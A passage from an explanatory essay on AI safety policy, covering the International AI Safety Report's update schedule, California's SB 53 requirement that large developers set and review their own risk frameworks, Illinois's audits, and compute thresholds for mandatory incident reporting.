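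Governments also need up-to-date evidence for these decisions. The International AI Safety Report, an expert review chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, first appeared in January 2025. The next full edition came in February 2026, but a yearly report could not keep up with the field, so its writers published two shorter updates in between, one on capabilities and risks in October 2025 and one on safeguards in November. Short updates take up experts' time and cover fewer subjects than a full edition. They are also only as current as the available evidence, and published studies often tested models already behind the frontier.

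### Rules about process

Lawmakers can also regulate how developers manage risk without setting a number for every safety measure. SB 53 requires large developers to define their own capability thresholds, explain how they test for them, and review the whole framework at least once a year. A company can therefore change its tests when models improve, without waiting for a new law. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* describes this approach as starting with transparency to collect evidence for later regulation.

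The drawback is that developers write many of the standards they have to meet. A company in California can face a penalty of up to $1 million for breaking its own framework, but it can also weaken the framework if it publishes the new version with a justification within 30 days. Illinois's yearly audit will make it harder to ignore a published framework, but the auditor will check whether the company complied with the law, not whether the capability thresholds it chose are strict enough.

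A compute threshold still determines who must follow these process rules. Developers who train models with more than 10^26 FLOP must report serious incidents with those models, but the California Legislature only encouraged them to report incidents with models below the threshold. A legislature could extend mandatory incident reporting to smaller models with fairly little burden on developers, who would have to file a report only when something went wrong. The state would then learn about dangerous models below the threshold without requiring a full risk framework from every small company, although only after an incident.
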